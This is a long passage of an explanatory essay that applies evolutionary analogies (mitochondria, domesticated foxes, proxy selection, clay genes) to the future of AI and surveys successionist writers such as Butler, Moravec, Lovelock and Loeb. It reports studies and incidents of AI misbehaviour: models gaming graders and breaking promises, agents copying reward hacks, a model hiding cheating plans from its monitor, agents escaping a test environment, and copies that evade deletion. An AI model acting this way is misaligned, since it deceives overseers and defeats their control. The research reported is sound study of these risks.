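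The history of the cell also doesn't clearly put humans in the mitochondrion's place. Kay and colleagues estimate that 85% of the early gene duplications they could date on the host's side happened before the merger, and infer that the host already had an internal skeleton and the beginnings of a nucleus. Chen and colleagues also found that mitochondria came late. Some biologists still think the merger came first and set off the other changes, partly because, as *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* notes, nobody has found a living complex cell whose ancestors never had mitochondria. That is weak evidence against a late merger, since complex cells without mitochondria could have existed and died out. If the merger was late, the older and more complex party took in a simpler one and stayed in control, and in a merger with AI, humans would be the older party.

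In the merger that produced mitochondria, being the host probably mattered less than being hard to replace. A cell with several bacteria inside could survive if one of them burst, but not if its own chromosomes spilled out, so DNA moved mostly from the bacteria to the host. Billions of people coordinated by one AI would be in the bacteria's position, because the system could lose any one of them. If thousands of AI copies worked for one government, the copies would be in that position.

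Companies already pass people's knowledge to AI by training it on what people write. People keep the knowledge they write down, but they may stop learning skills that AI can supply, much as mitochondria lost genes once the host could deliver the proteins. People could still relearn a skill from books and teachers, while a mitochondrion has no comparable way to recover a lost gene.

### Sharing a mind without sharing descendants

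When people imagine merging with AI, they usually picture a shared mind rather than shared offspring. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that either could happen without the other. A beehive reproduces as a unit, but this doesn't give it a single set of memories. Someone might also think so closely with an AI for 60 years that neither could manage alone, and then die without passing the arrangement on. That would be a profound change in a human life, but not an evolutionary transition.

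Shi distinguishes five levels of integration. In the first, people use AI as a tool they could put down without changing how they think. In the second, which is common today, AI organises information for them, but they set the goals and judge the results. In the third, which Shi considers emerging, the person and the AI have stable routines in which each one's next step depends on the other's. In the fourth, a shared history of records and corrections shapes what both do next. The fifth, which has no established case, is the only level where the person and the AI jointly maintain memories that either can revise and that the person can use across different parts of life.

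Researchers could test this by checking whether a person's recollection changes the AI's record, and whether the AI's reminders change what the person later remembers or infers. Heavy use wouldn't be enough to show a merger, since a driver may be lost without satellite navigation even though it remains an outside aid.

### Whether merger would be better than replacement

One view is that a merger in which humans took the mitochondrion's place would be far better than replacement, because people would still exist and the AI would need them. Judged by numbers, mitochondria have done very well, with hundreds or thousands in many human cells. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since past transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life. People already give up some independence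 to live in societies, and most would not want it back.

The other answer is that a merger could preserve humanity while destroying most of what people value about being human. The stability that Hochberg mentions is that of the whole, and maintaining it may harm the parts. Cells break down worn-out mitochondria, and in most animals the father's mitochondria are destroyed soon after fertilisation. Nobody minds this, but it would matter very much if the parts were people. Rainey wrote in 2023 that if humans evolved into something like a beehive, with one breeding line and everyone else working for it, the result would be "truly horrific" to people alive now. His human–AI merger would still let people have children, but an AI that coordinated reproduction could decide who had them.

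The first answer is right if the only alternative is extinction and life inside the merger is still worth living. It is a much weaker reason to seek a merger, because people could instead keep the ability to switch AI off. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer towards cooperation that preserves human agency. Such a merger would be quite unlike the one that produced mitochondria.

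A merger might not prevent replacement. Chen and colleagues report that *Monocercomonoides exilis*, a single-celled organism whose ancestors had mitochondria, appears to have lost them entirely. It lives where there is little oxygen, so it didn't need them for energy. Mitochondria also had the essential job of helping to make the iron-sulphur clusters that many proteins need, but its ancestors picked up genes from other bacteria that could do this instead. An AI could likewise find another source for the energy that humans supplied, and human reproduction is useful to it only while it needs humans.

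## Domestic animals and AI systems that evolve

Cattle, dogs and maize depend on people, though less completely than mitochondria depend on cells. People decide which of them reproduce, and thousands of years of selective breeding have made most domestic animals easier to manage than their wild ancestors. AI companies also decide which of their models to copy and which to retire. If that amounts to domestication, it is a more reassuring precedent for AI than what happened to gorillas or the birds of Guam.

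The fear that machines might come to domesticate people is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". Whether people remain the breeders depends on what kind of selection acts on AI and whether people can tell which traits they are selecting.

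### What natural selection needs

Natural selection needs three conditions, which a merger of people and AI would also have to meet: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set these out in 1970, and none of them requires genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI meets all three, because companies run many different models, base new versions on old ones, and copy the successful ones more. He counts imitation as a form of heredity. Microsoft, for example, gave up Internet Explorer and later built a browser on the technology behind Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival's product.

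Hendrycks relies on an equation by George Price that describes how any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is an individual's score for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how far its copies' scores differ from its own. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if high scorers leave more copies, and E is an average over all individuals. The Cov term gives the effect of selection, and the E term gives the effect of changes made during copying.

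Suppose two AI designs are equally common and score 4 and 8 out of 10 for obedience. The less obedient design gets more done, so it leaves three copies for every one that the other leaves. This selection lowers the average obedience score from 6 to 5. But if developers then retrain every copy to score 2 points higher, the average rises to 7. AI can therefore become more obedient even while natural selection favors disobedience, as long as developers keep correcting the copies and know what to correct.

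### Why competition might favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens people's efforts to make AI safe. If so, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, in the sense that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. This helps spread the killers' genes without their intending it, whereas a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

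He gives an example from business. One company tells its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The competitor's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when that is profitable, so the competitor does better and other companies copy it. Checking an AI's work also costs money, so companies stop checking after months without a mistake. An AI that persuades its owners they don't need an off-switch stays in use longer than one that doesn't.

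Building some well-behaved AIs would not solve this problem, because less scrupulous ones could outcompete them. The problem could also develop quickly, since software can go through millions of generations in a human lifetime. Animals evolve to help relatives and return favours, but Hendrycks doesn't expect such behaviour to protect people from AIs that are unrelated to them and have little to gain from their help.

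The business example depends on how often lawbreakers are caught and how severely courts punish them. If penalties reliably exceeded the profit from breaking the law, the law-abiding AI would win. Hendrycks accepts that enough cooperation between governments and companies could prevent this kind of selection. He therefore predicts what unrestrained competition would produce, but leaves open how unrestrained it will be.

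### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. It separates two situations that Hendrycks treats together: a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in open environments without human control.

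AI researchers already breed a lot of software. They improve prompts, for example, in much the way Danny Hillis evolved his sorting programs. A more ambitious system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on coding problems. Because the programs rewrite code, they can get better at improving themselves. Müller and colleagues think this brings AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees because people chose the coding tests that determine which programs survive.

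The best-known digital ecosystem is Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, without anyone setting them a goal. Some evolved into parasites, which saved effort by using their neighbours' copying instructions. The neighbours evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. These were very simple programs in a sealed environment, so Tierra is good evidence that selfish behaviour can evolve without intelligence. Müller and colleagues make the same point with the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of far more intelligent mammals.

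AI could also evolve faster than organisms. Developers can save what a model has learned and start every later copy from there, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built at work. AI systems might also find useful code written for something else and add it to themselves. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria that pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria instead of developing resistance through their own mutations.

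Antibiotics are also the model for Müller and colleagues' main warning, that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Suppose a million copies of an unwanted AI are running, and 100 of them can hide from the software built to delete them. The software deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of those that can hide, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 that can hide. If these multiply back to a million in the same proportions, about 48,000 can hide. A second round of deletion leaves about 950 ordinary copies and 24,000 that can hide, so their share has risen from 0.01% to 96%.

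This is why the three researchers want such strict rules. They propose that people approve each act of replication and that developers track modified models as if they were genetic material. They think central human control over AI reproduction has to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. People have already lost that control over models whose weights anyone can download and modify. So far, though, it is mostly people who copy these models, for their own reasons.

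### Guided selection

Boudry and Friederich answered Hendrycks in 2025. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and that it has made many breeds gentler and more obedient. A dog that bites people will often leave no puppies, because its owner has it killed or keeps it from mating. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that follow only if nobody is guiding the selection.

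Boudry and Friederich base this on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. A population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Godfrey-Smith treats each respect as a dimension of a space, with textbook natural selection in one corner. The table gives three of the differences they discuss.

| | Textbook natural selection | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mostly small, random changes | Often large changes that engineers design |
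| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

The last row matters most to their argument. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill.

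They also doubt that competition between companies makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash and partly because regulators insist on safety. Nuclear power has become safer too.

But passengers and regulators can select for safe planes because crashes are hard to hide, whereas an AI could behave well in every test and badly somewhere that nobody looks. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, and that although they occasionally produced something harmful by surprise, such as a poisonous potato, they did not select for selfishness.

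But unlike a potato, an advanced AI might work out what the breeder wants and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think this argument is circular, since an AI would have to be selfish already to do that. That is a good reply to the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing. It is less reassuring if selfish behaviour can arise by accident in training, because selection could then preserve the versions that hid it.

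Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with domestic animals for a different reason. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape, whereas breeders mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, wool and larger seeds, which don't help an animal or plant escape. Boudry answers that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability, and the programs now beat every grandmaster without being any harder to control. But chess programs contain no information about people or computers, so they are weak evidence about systems that can write software and plan.

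### Breeding foxes for tameness

Some breeders have selected animals directly for being easy to control. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia to see whether selection for tameness alone would make them doglike. He started with 100 females and 30 males from fur farms, choosing the calmest he could find. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from its early days and later led it, described the first 40 years in *American Scientist* in 1999.

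The researchers tested each pup monthly from the age of one month by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At about seven months, when the foxes were nearly adult, the researchers graded them for tameness, from those that fled or bit to those that wagged their tails and whined. They let only the tamest breed, about 5% of males and 20% of females. They didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that differences in tameness would mostly reflect genes.

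By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human company that the researchers added a new top grade, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked the researchers. They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70% to 80% by the late 1990s. The researchers also bred another line for aggression, and those foxes became fiercer.

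The tame foxes changed in ways that nobody had selected for. About 12% had a white patch on the head, compared with under 1% of ordinary farm foxes, and curled tails also became more common. Floppy ears, which popular accounts often mention, were rare in both groups, at about 0.2%. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness altered the hormones that control development, and that this produced many of the differences between domestic animals and their wild relatives.

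Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the Siberian foxes back to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show Canadian foxes that were friendly to people and had white patches. Belyaev therefore didn't start with wild animals, and some of the traits he attributed to his experiment already existed. With so few founders, chance could also have made some traits more common. Trut and colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes had been much less tame than theirs.

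The criticism weakens the claims about tails and coats much more than the result for behaviour. Under steady selection, the friendliest foxes went from rare to common, while the line bred for aggression became more aggressive. This supports Boudry and Friederich, since the breeders got the temperament they selected for without knowing which genes were involved. But their success also depended on the foxes' responding honestly, because a fox that hated people could not have pretended to be friendly for seven months in order to be allowed to breed.

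### Selecting on a visible proxy

Breeders often can't measure the trait they want. For example, they can't weigh the meat on a bull they hope to breed from, so they scan the living animal with ultrasound and select on the scan. The scan is a proxy, a measure that stands in for the trait. How well this works depends on the genetic correlation, r, between the proxy and the trait, which runs from 1 (the genes that raise one also raise the other) through 0 (no connection) to −1 (the genes that raise one lower the other).

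The gains in each generation are:

gain in the visible trait = i × h

gain in the hidden trait = i × h × r

Here i is the intensity of selection, which is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above the average on the visible trait, and h is the square root of the heritability, h², which measures how closely offspring resemble their parents. Each trait's gain is in standard deviations of the genetic differences in that trait, so the hidden trait moves only r times as far as the visible one.

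At the selection rates used for the foxes, choosing the top 5% of males gives an intensity of 2.06 and choosing the top 20% of females gives 1.40, for an average of 1.73. If the heritability of the visible trait is 0.36, h is 0.6 and the visible gain is 1.73 × 0.6 = 1.04 per generation. The table shows the gains after five generations, assuming r and h stay the same.

| Genetic correlation | Gain in the visible trait | Gain in the hidden trait |
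|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 5.2 | −1.0 |

Suppose the visible trait is an AI's score on a test of good behaviour, and the hidden trait is how well it behaves when nobody is checking. The score improves by the same amount in every row, so developers who saw only the score couldn't tell which row applied to them. Stricter selection wouldn't help, because it multiplies both gains. They would need a separate measure of the hidden trait.

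The bottom row also describes Müller and colleagues' worry about cognitive ability. If the changes that make an AI more capable also make it slightly harder to control, selecting for capability will gradually erode control even though nobody wants that. Boudry's chess programs would belong in the row where r is zero. Nobody has measured r for general AI systems, and it may change. Selection can change it in animals too, so breeders trust these formulas for only a few generations. In AI, it could fall suddenly if a model learned to recognise the test.

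### What AI training selects for

Selection also takes place among the behaviours of a single model during training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more common.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of attempts and scores better than average by an advantage Ā, each batch of training adds this amount to the logarithm of its weight:

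Δθ = c × π × Ā

The constant c depends on how the developers train the model. The rarer a behaviour is, the more slowly it multiplies, because training has fewer chances to reinforce it, whereas in ordinary natural selection a rare gene with a steady advantage multiplies at the same rate however rare it is. With a steady advantage, a behaviour would take about ten times as long to grow from 0.1% to 1% of attempts as from 1% to 10%. The Beam developers found that a behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage together predicted changes better than its frequency alone. Selection of this kind is easier to foresee than evolution in the wild, provided developers look for the behaviour before training starts.

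A model can score well because it does what its developers want or because it has learned to work out what the grader wants. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other said that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. They used training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test.

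Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so its honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Companies also give models safety training before releasing them, so these figures don't show how a released model would behave. But Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training may only teach such a model what graders reward in particular situations.

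As training continued, good behaviour in a test became a less reliable sign of good behaviour elsewhere. The foxes in the breeding example could not behave well only when tested. Such behaviour is still far from the selfishness that Hendrycks fears, because a model that tries to please its grader need not care about its own survival.

The trend may arise partly because pleasing the grader helps on every kind of task. Suppose developers divide a fixed amount of training among 100 kinds of task instead of 10. A trick that works on only one kind now gets a tenth of the practice, while the habit of working out what the grader wants gets as much as before. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training should therefore make reward-seeking more likely, even if it is very rare at the start. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues made a similar prediction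 in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread in training. This is awkward for developers because varied training is also the usual way to correct a model that has learned narrow tricks.

Behaviour can also spread between AI agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The rules prohibited cheating and required agents to report problems they couldn't solve. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

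Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. They may have learned the method from the rejected work. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

This is an example of the tangled inheritance that Boudry and Friederich describe, in which traits pass between contemporaries as well as from parents to offspring. They think such mixing makes evolution less Darwinian, but here it let cheating spread within minutes or hours. On a second problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid planted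 the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so it is unclear how often cheating spreads this way in ordinary work.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry wrote a short response to *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*, which had published the original paper. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July 2026 in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry continued the argument on his blog in *What Does AI Want?*

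They disagree most deeply about goals. Boudry thinks people use the word for both an animal's lasting drives, which belong to a single self and include a powerful urge to survive, and a program's narrow targets, which apply only while it is doing a task. A language model that nobody is using does nothing. He thinks lasting drives would take a very long period of unsupervised natural selection to develop. The reply in *PNAS* doesn't discuss what goals are, and its argument requires only behaviour that spreads. Boudry is right that nothing in the o3 results looks like an animal's will to live. However, companies are building agents that work on one task for increasingly long periods, and instrumental convergence could give such an agent a reason to keep running without any evolved drive.

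Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives an AI leverage over people that it could use to gain new abilities, including reproduction. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive, just as they only appear to be in love when they write a romantic scene. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds in a fuller sense because its genes spread if the trick works, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

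That may be true of many deployed models, but not during training, when an answer that fools the grader makes similar answers more common. Boudry also points out that companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. This helps only if retraining removes the deception rather than the signs of it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans, much as bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

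Both sides expect people to select AI by its outward behaviour, because nobody fully understands what happens inside it. Müller and colleagues reasonably worry that tests of behaviour will miss rare disasters. Even if an AI passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 3,300 tries, which could still mean 300,000 failures in a billion tasks. Boudry answers that breeders always selected on outward behaviour too. That is true, but a company may run millions of copies of a model it has misjudged, whereas a breeder's misjudgement affected a single dog.

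Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, we must prepare for the worst. Boudry objects that caution can also kill. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of a risk of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. His examples are good reasons to consider the harm a precaution could do before adopting it. He accepts that stricter rules can make sense for catastrophic and irreversible dangers, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely such a catastrophe is.

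They also disagree about how near the danger is. Boudry argues that AI has been under human control for its whole history, whereas the virus behind COVID came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time. Müller and colleagues reply that AI may be starting to become independent. Researchers have demonstrated AI systems copying themselves without human help, and in July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that copying is not evolution, and neither is escaping. A population of AI systems would evolve only if the copies also varied, passed on their differences and kept finding machines to run on.

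### AIs that reproduce without supervision

Both sides accept that AIs which reproduced and competed without supervision could become selfish and dangerous. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral, when they escape and choose their own mates. They expect feral AIs to resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks somebody will probably release one anyway, by accident or on purpose. He also agrees that efforts to delete feral AIs would favour the ones hardest to delete.

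Boudry doesn't expect this to end in disaster. Computer viruses and the software that hunts them have been improving for decades without either side winning, and he thinks obedient AIs would hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. However, a fungus that infects amphibians has probably driven about 90 species extinct since the 1970s, partly because it can survive on other hosts when one becomes rare. Boudry mentions that humans wiped out many large mammals, but considers this an exception because the animals had no comparably intelligent defenders. His case therefore depends on the obedient AIs being capable enough and truly obedient, which developers find hard to verify.

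Avoiding this situation would require some way to tell when a system is close to evolving by itself. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking for five things:

1. The system can start new copies of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next.
3. It can change them, for example by rewriting its own code.
4. Something rewards some versions over others, such as test scores, sales or avoiding detection.
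5. It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

Many AI agents already have several of these properties, and a system could have all five even if people approved every copy. Rana and Singh therefore also propose firm limits. An agent should not be able to rent computers or deploy itself without supervision, and developers should be able to revoke any version. Developers would also record each version's ancestry, as breeders record pedigrees, so that investigators could trace a harmful trait to its source. These rules would help with companies that follow them, but would do much less to stop someone from deliberately releasing a self-copying agent.

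## Proposals that welcome machine successors

For more than 150 years, a few writers have expected machines to take over from humans and have presented this as welcome, or at least as nothing to fear. They usually describe it as the next step in a long natural history.

### Samuel Butler: humans as domestic animals

Butler's prediction about horses and dogs comes from a letter he wrote to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. His *Canterbury Pieces* reprints it as "Darwin Among the Machines". Butler wrote that plants had developed from minerals, animals had followed plants, and a "mechanical kingdom" had now appeared. He argued that machines improve because people keep the useful ones, just as animals improve through natural selection. People were also making machines better at regulating themselves, and Butler thought this ability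 would do for machines what intellect had done for humans.

His precedent is the domestication of animals, with machines as the keepers and people as the livestock. Machines need people to fuel them, repair them and above all build new ones, so he expected them to treat people as kindly as people treat livestock. He even thought people would probably be better off domesticated than they are now.

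The letter ends by calling for "war to the death" against machines. Butler argues that if people can't destroy every machine, this proves they are already slaves. He was probably being playful, and two years later he took almost the opposite view in the same newspaper. He now treated tools as extra limbs that people add to their bodies, which makes a human a "machinate mammal". On that view, better machines make humans more capable and do not succeed them.

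Butler saw that machines would stop depending on people if they could reproduce by themselves, though he thought this was a long way off. The later decline of horses is not an encouraging precedent. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, cars and lorries took over their work. People bred fewer horses because they had less use for them, not because they had become crueller, and many of the remaining horses had easier lives.

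### Hans Moravec: a second genetic takeover

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took his precedent from the origin of life. RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, is so complicated that its origin is hard to explain. The Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay came first. Clay crystals grow from solution, break, and grow again from the pieces. If the pieces copied the original crystal's flaws, and some flaws helped crystals grow or stay in place, clay could evolve. Molecules such as RNA might at first have helped the clay, for example by stabilising it. But RNA stores information far more efficiently, so it could eventually have replaced the clay, in what Cairns-Smith called a genetic takeover.

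In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) argued that a second takeover had begun. People pass on information through libraries and computers as well as through genes. This culture still depends on human bodies, but each year machines do more of the work of maintaining it. Once they can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, he wrote, "the new genetic takeover will be complete".

The evidence for the first takeover is poor. Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of comments on the theory, quotes Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's objection that nobody has convincingly shown heredity in clay. *The Origin of Life* quotes Christopher Wills and Jeffrey Bada, who thought minerals couldn't carry enough information for even the most primitive life. In *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis*, Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues (2007) tested the idea on a crystal easier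 to study than clay. They split flawed "mother" crystals, grew "daughters" from the pieces, and compared the patterns of flaws. The daughters inherited flaws but also gained many new ones, and Bart Kahr, one of the researchers, concluded that the copying was too inaccurate for the crystals to work as genes.

The physicist Paul Davies thinks the principle of genetic takeover is sound whether or not clay was involved. He may be right, but a takeover from clay may never have happened, so it can't make a similar event more likely. The change from RNA to DNA is a better-supported candidate, since many biologists think RNA carried hereditary information first. RNA is still essential to every cell, so a takeover need not eliminate what it replaces.

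Moravec's forecasts for humans varied. In *Mind Children*, cultural change sweeps the human race away. *The Age of Robots* (1993) begins with a more comfortable future, in which robot companies do all the work while human voters tax them and live on pensions from birth. The companies want to obey the law because it is built into their software, and law-abiding companies suppress any that go wrong. People may turn themselves into robots only if they leave Earth and give up their votes and pensions.

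In Moravec's scenario, the danger comes from space, where companies do their riskiest research. If a company on Earth fails, its machines in the asteroid belt keep running unsupervised and redesign themselves, and the laws built into them gradually lose their force. In Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He expected it to want Earth's resources eventually, and didn't think humanity would last long after that. But he thought the end would be "swift and painless", and that the machines would recreate people in simulations out of curiosity about their own origins. The Futurist (1999) reported that he was by then suggesting that people might live like pets or like animals in a nature reserve.

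The clay theory can't help anyone choose between these forecasts, because clay had no interests to protect. The forecasts depend on whether people can keep control of machines that rewrite themselves, and Moravec admitted to Platt that his system of controls was unstable.

### James Lovelock: machines that need a cool planet

James Lovelock is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep Earth fit for life. Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, adapted from his 2019 book *Novacene*, predicts that "cyborgs" will soon be thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He means electronic beings that will design and build themselves, starting from the AI that people have made. His precedent is the first organisms to produce oxygen by photosynthesis. They prepared the way for animals, as he thinks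 people are now doing for cyborgs.

Lovelock expects cyborgs to see people as people see plants, because human thought would be so slow by comparison. They might put live humans on show, as Kew Gardens does with plants. But he predicts no war, because cyborgs will need living things to keep the planet cool.

His argument starts from the Sun, which gives out about 20% more heat than it did 3.5 billion years ago. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* reports his estimate that this is enough to heat Earth's surface to 50°C, compared with an actual average of about 15°C. Life prevents this by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Plankton use carbon to build shells that become chalk and limestone, and plants and microbes speed up the weathering of rock, which also removes carbon dioxide. In *Gaia’s Fever*, Lovelock sets 47°C as the limit for any kind of life on an ocean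 planet. Above that, he argues, evaporating water would trap ever more heat until Earth became like Venus, where even silicon-based intelligence could not survive.

The danger to machines is the runaway heating that Lovelock thinks would follow a temperature of 47°C. That temperature would not itself harm them, since computer chips routinely run hotter and engineers design some car electronics to work at 125°C.

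A lifeless Earth might reach his limit of 47°C. In 1989 David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk estimated that without life the planet would be about 15°C warmer if life makes weathering ten times as fast, 30°C warmer if a hundred times, and 45°C warmer if a thousand times. Added to today's average of 15°C, these increases give 30°C, 45°C and 60°C, so only the highest estimate exceeds the limit.

It would also take a long time. Volcanoes release roughly 0.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the air holds about 3,300 billion tonnes, so volcanoes would need about 11,000 years to double that amount even if nothing removed any. Dead forests and soils would release their carbon sooner, perhaps doubling the amount in the air within a few centuries, but one doubling warms the planet by only about 3°C.

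Machines that could run a planet would therefore have thousands of years to replace what life does for the climate. To stop carbon dioxide from slowly building up, they would have to remove about as much as volcanoes add, which is less than 1% of what people now emit by burning fossil fuels. As the Sun grew brighter over hundreds of millions of years, they would also have to block some of its light. They might not need Earth at all. Moravec wrote that sunlit space is as benign for electronics as it is lethal for living things. This is slightly overstated, because a machine in a vacuum can't use air or water to carry its heat away, but space probes have operated under that constraint for decades.

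A more damaging objection is that a machine could need the biosphere without needing people. Plants, plankton and microbes cool the planet, while people burn fossil fuels and cut down forests. A machine that needed a cool planet might protect forests and get rid of people. Lovelock's reassurance was also temporary, because he wrote that cyborgs would need the organic world "initially at least" and expected their age to end nearly 4 billion years of biological life.

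### Avi Loeb: the longest-lasting minds

Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist, values AI mainly because it could last. In *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, he describes a progression from a soup of chemicals, through Darwinian selection, to humans and then to AI systems that could travel between the stars and outlast them. He calls these systems the "ultimate winners" of the survival of the fittest. He thinks people may destroy themselves within centuries, but that their consciousness could pass to AI "avatars", which would pursue human goals as if they were our children.

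Evolutionary success requires leaving copies, which is different from lasting a long time. A machine can also last without staying intelligent. The Voyager 1 probe, launched in 1977, may drift through the galaxy for billions of years, but its power is already running out. An AI that outlived stars would have to find energy and repair itself the whole time. Loeb also says that microbes may be better at long-term survival than intelligent species like ours. If longevity is the measure, bacteria are already well ahead of us, having existed for more than three billion years.

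Loeb and Lovelock draw opposite conclusions about the rest of the universe. Loeb leads a project that searches for objects made by alien technology, since civilisations around older stars could have built AI long ago. Lovelock argued that such AI would have spread everywhere by now, so the absence of any sign of it means that humans are the first intelligent species. If he was right, the path from microbes to thinking machines can't be common, and no one has yet seen it completed, even on Earth.

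### From prediction to approval

Successionism is the view that the replacement of humans by AI would be acceptable or good. People can expect replacement without holding this view. Butler, for example, expected it and called for war against the machines. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* makes the same distinction, and finds the "wholehearted advocacy" of humanity's end more remarkable than predicting it.

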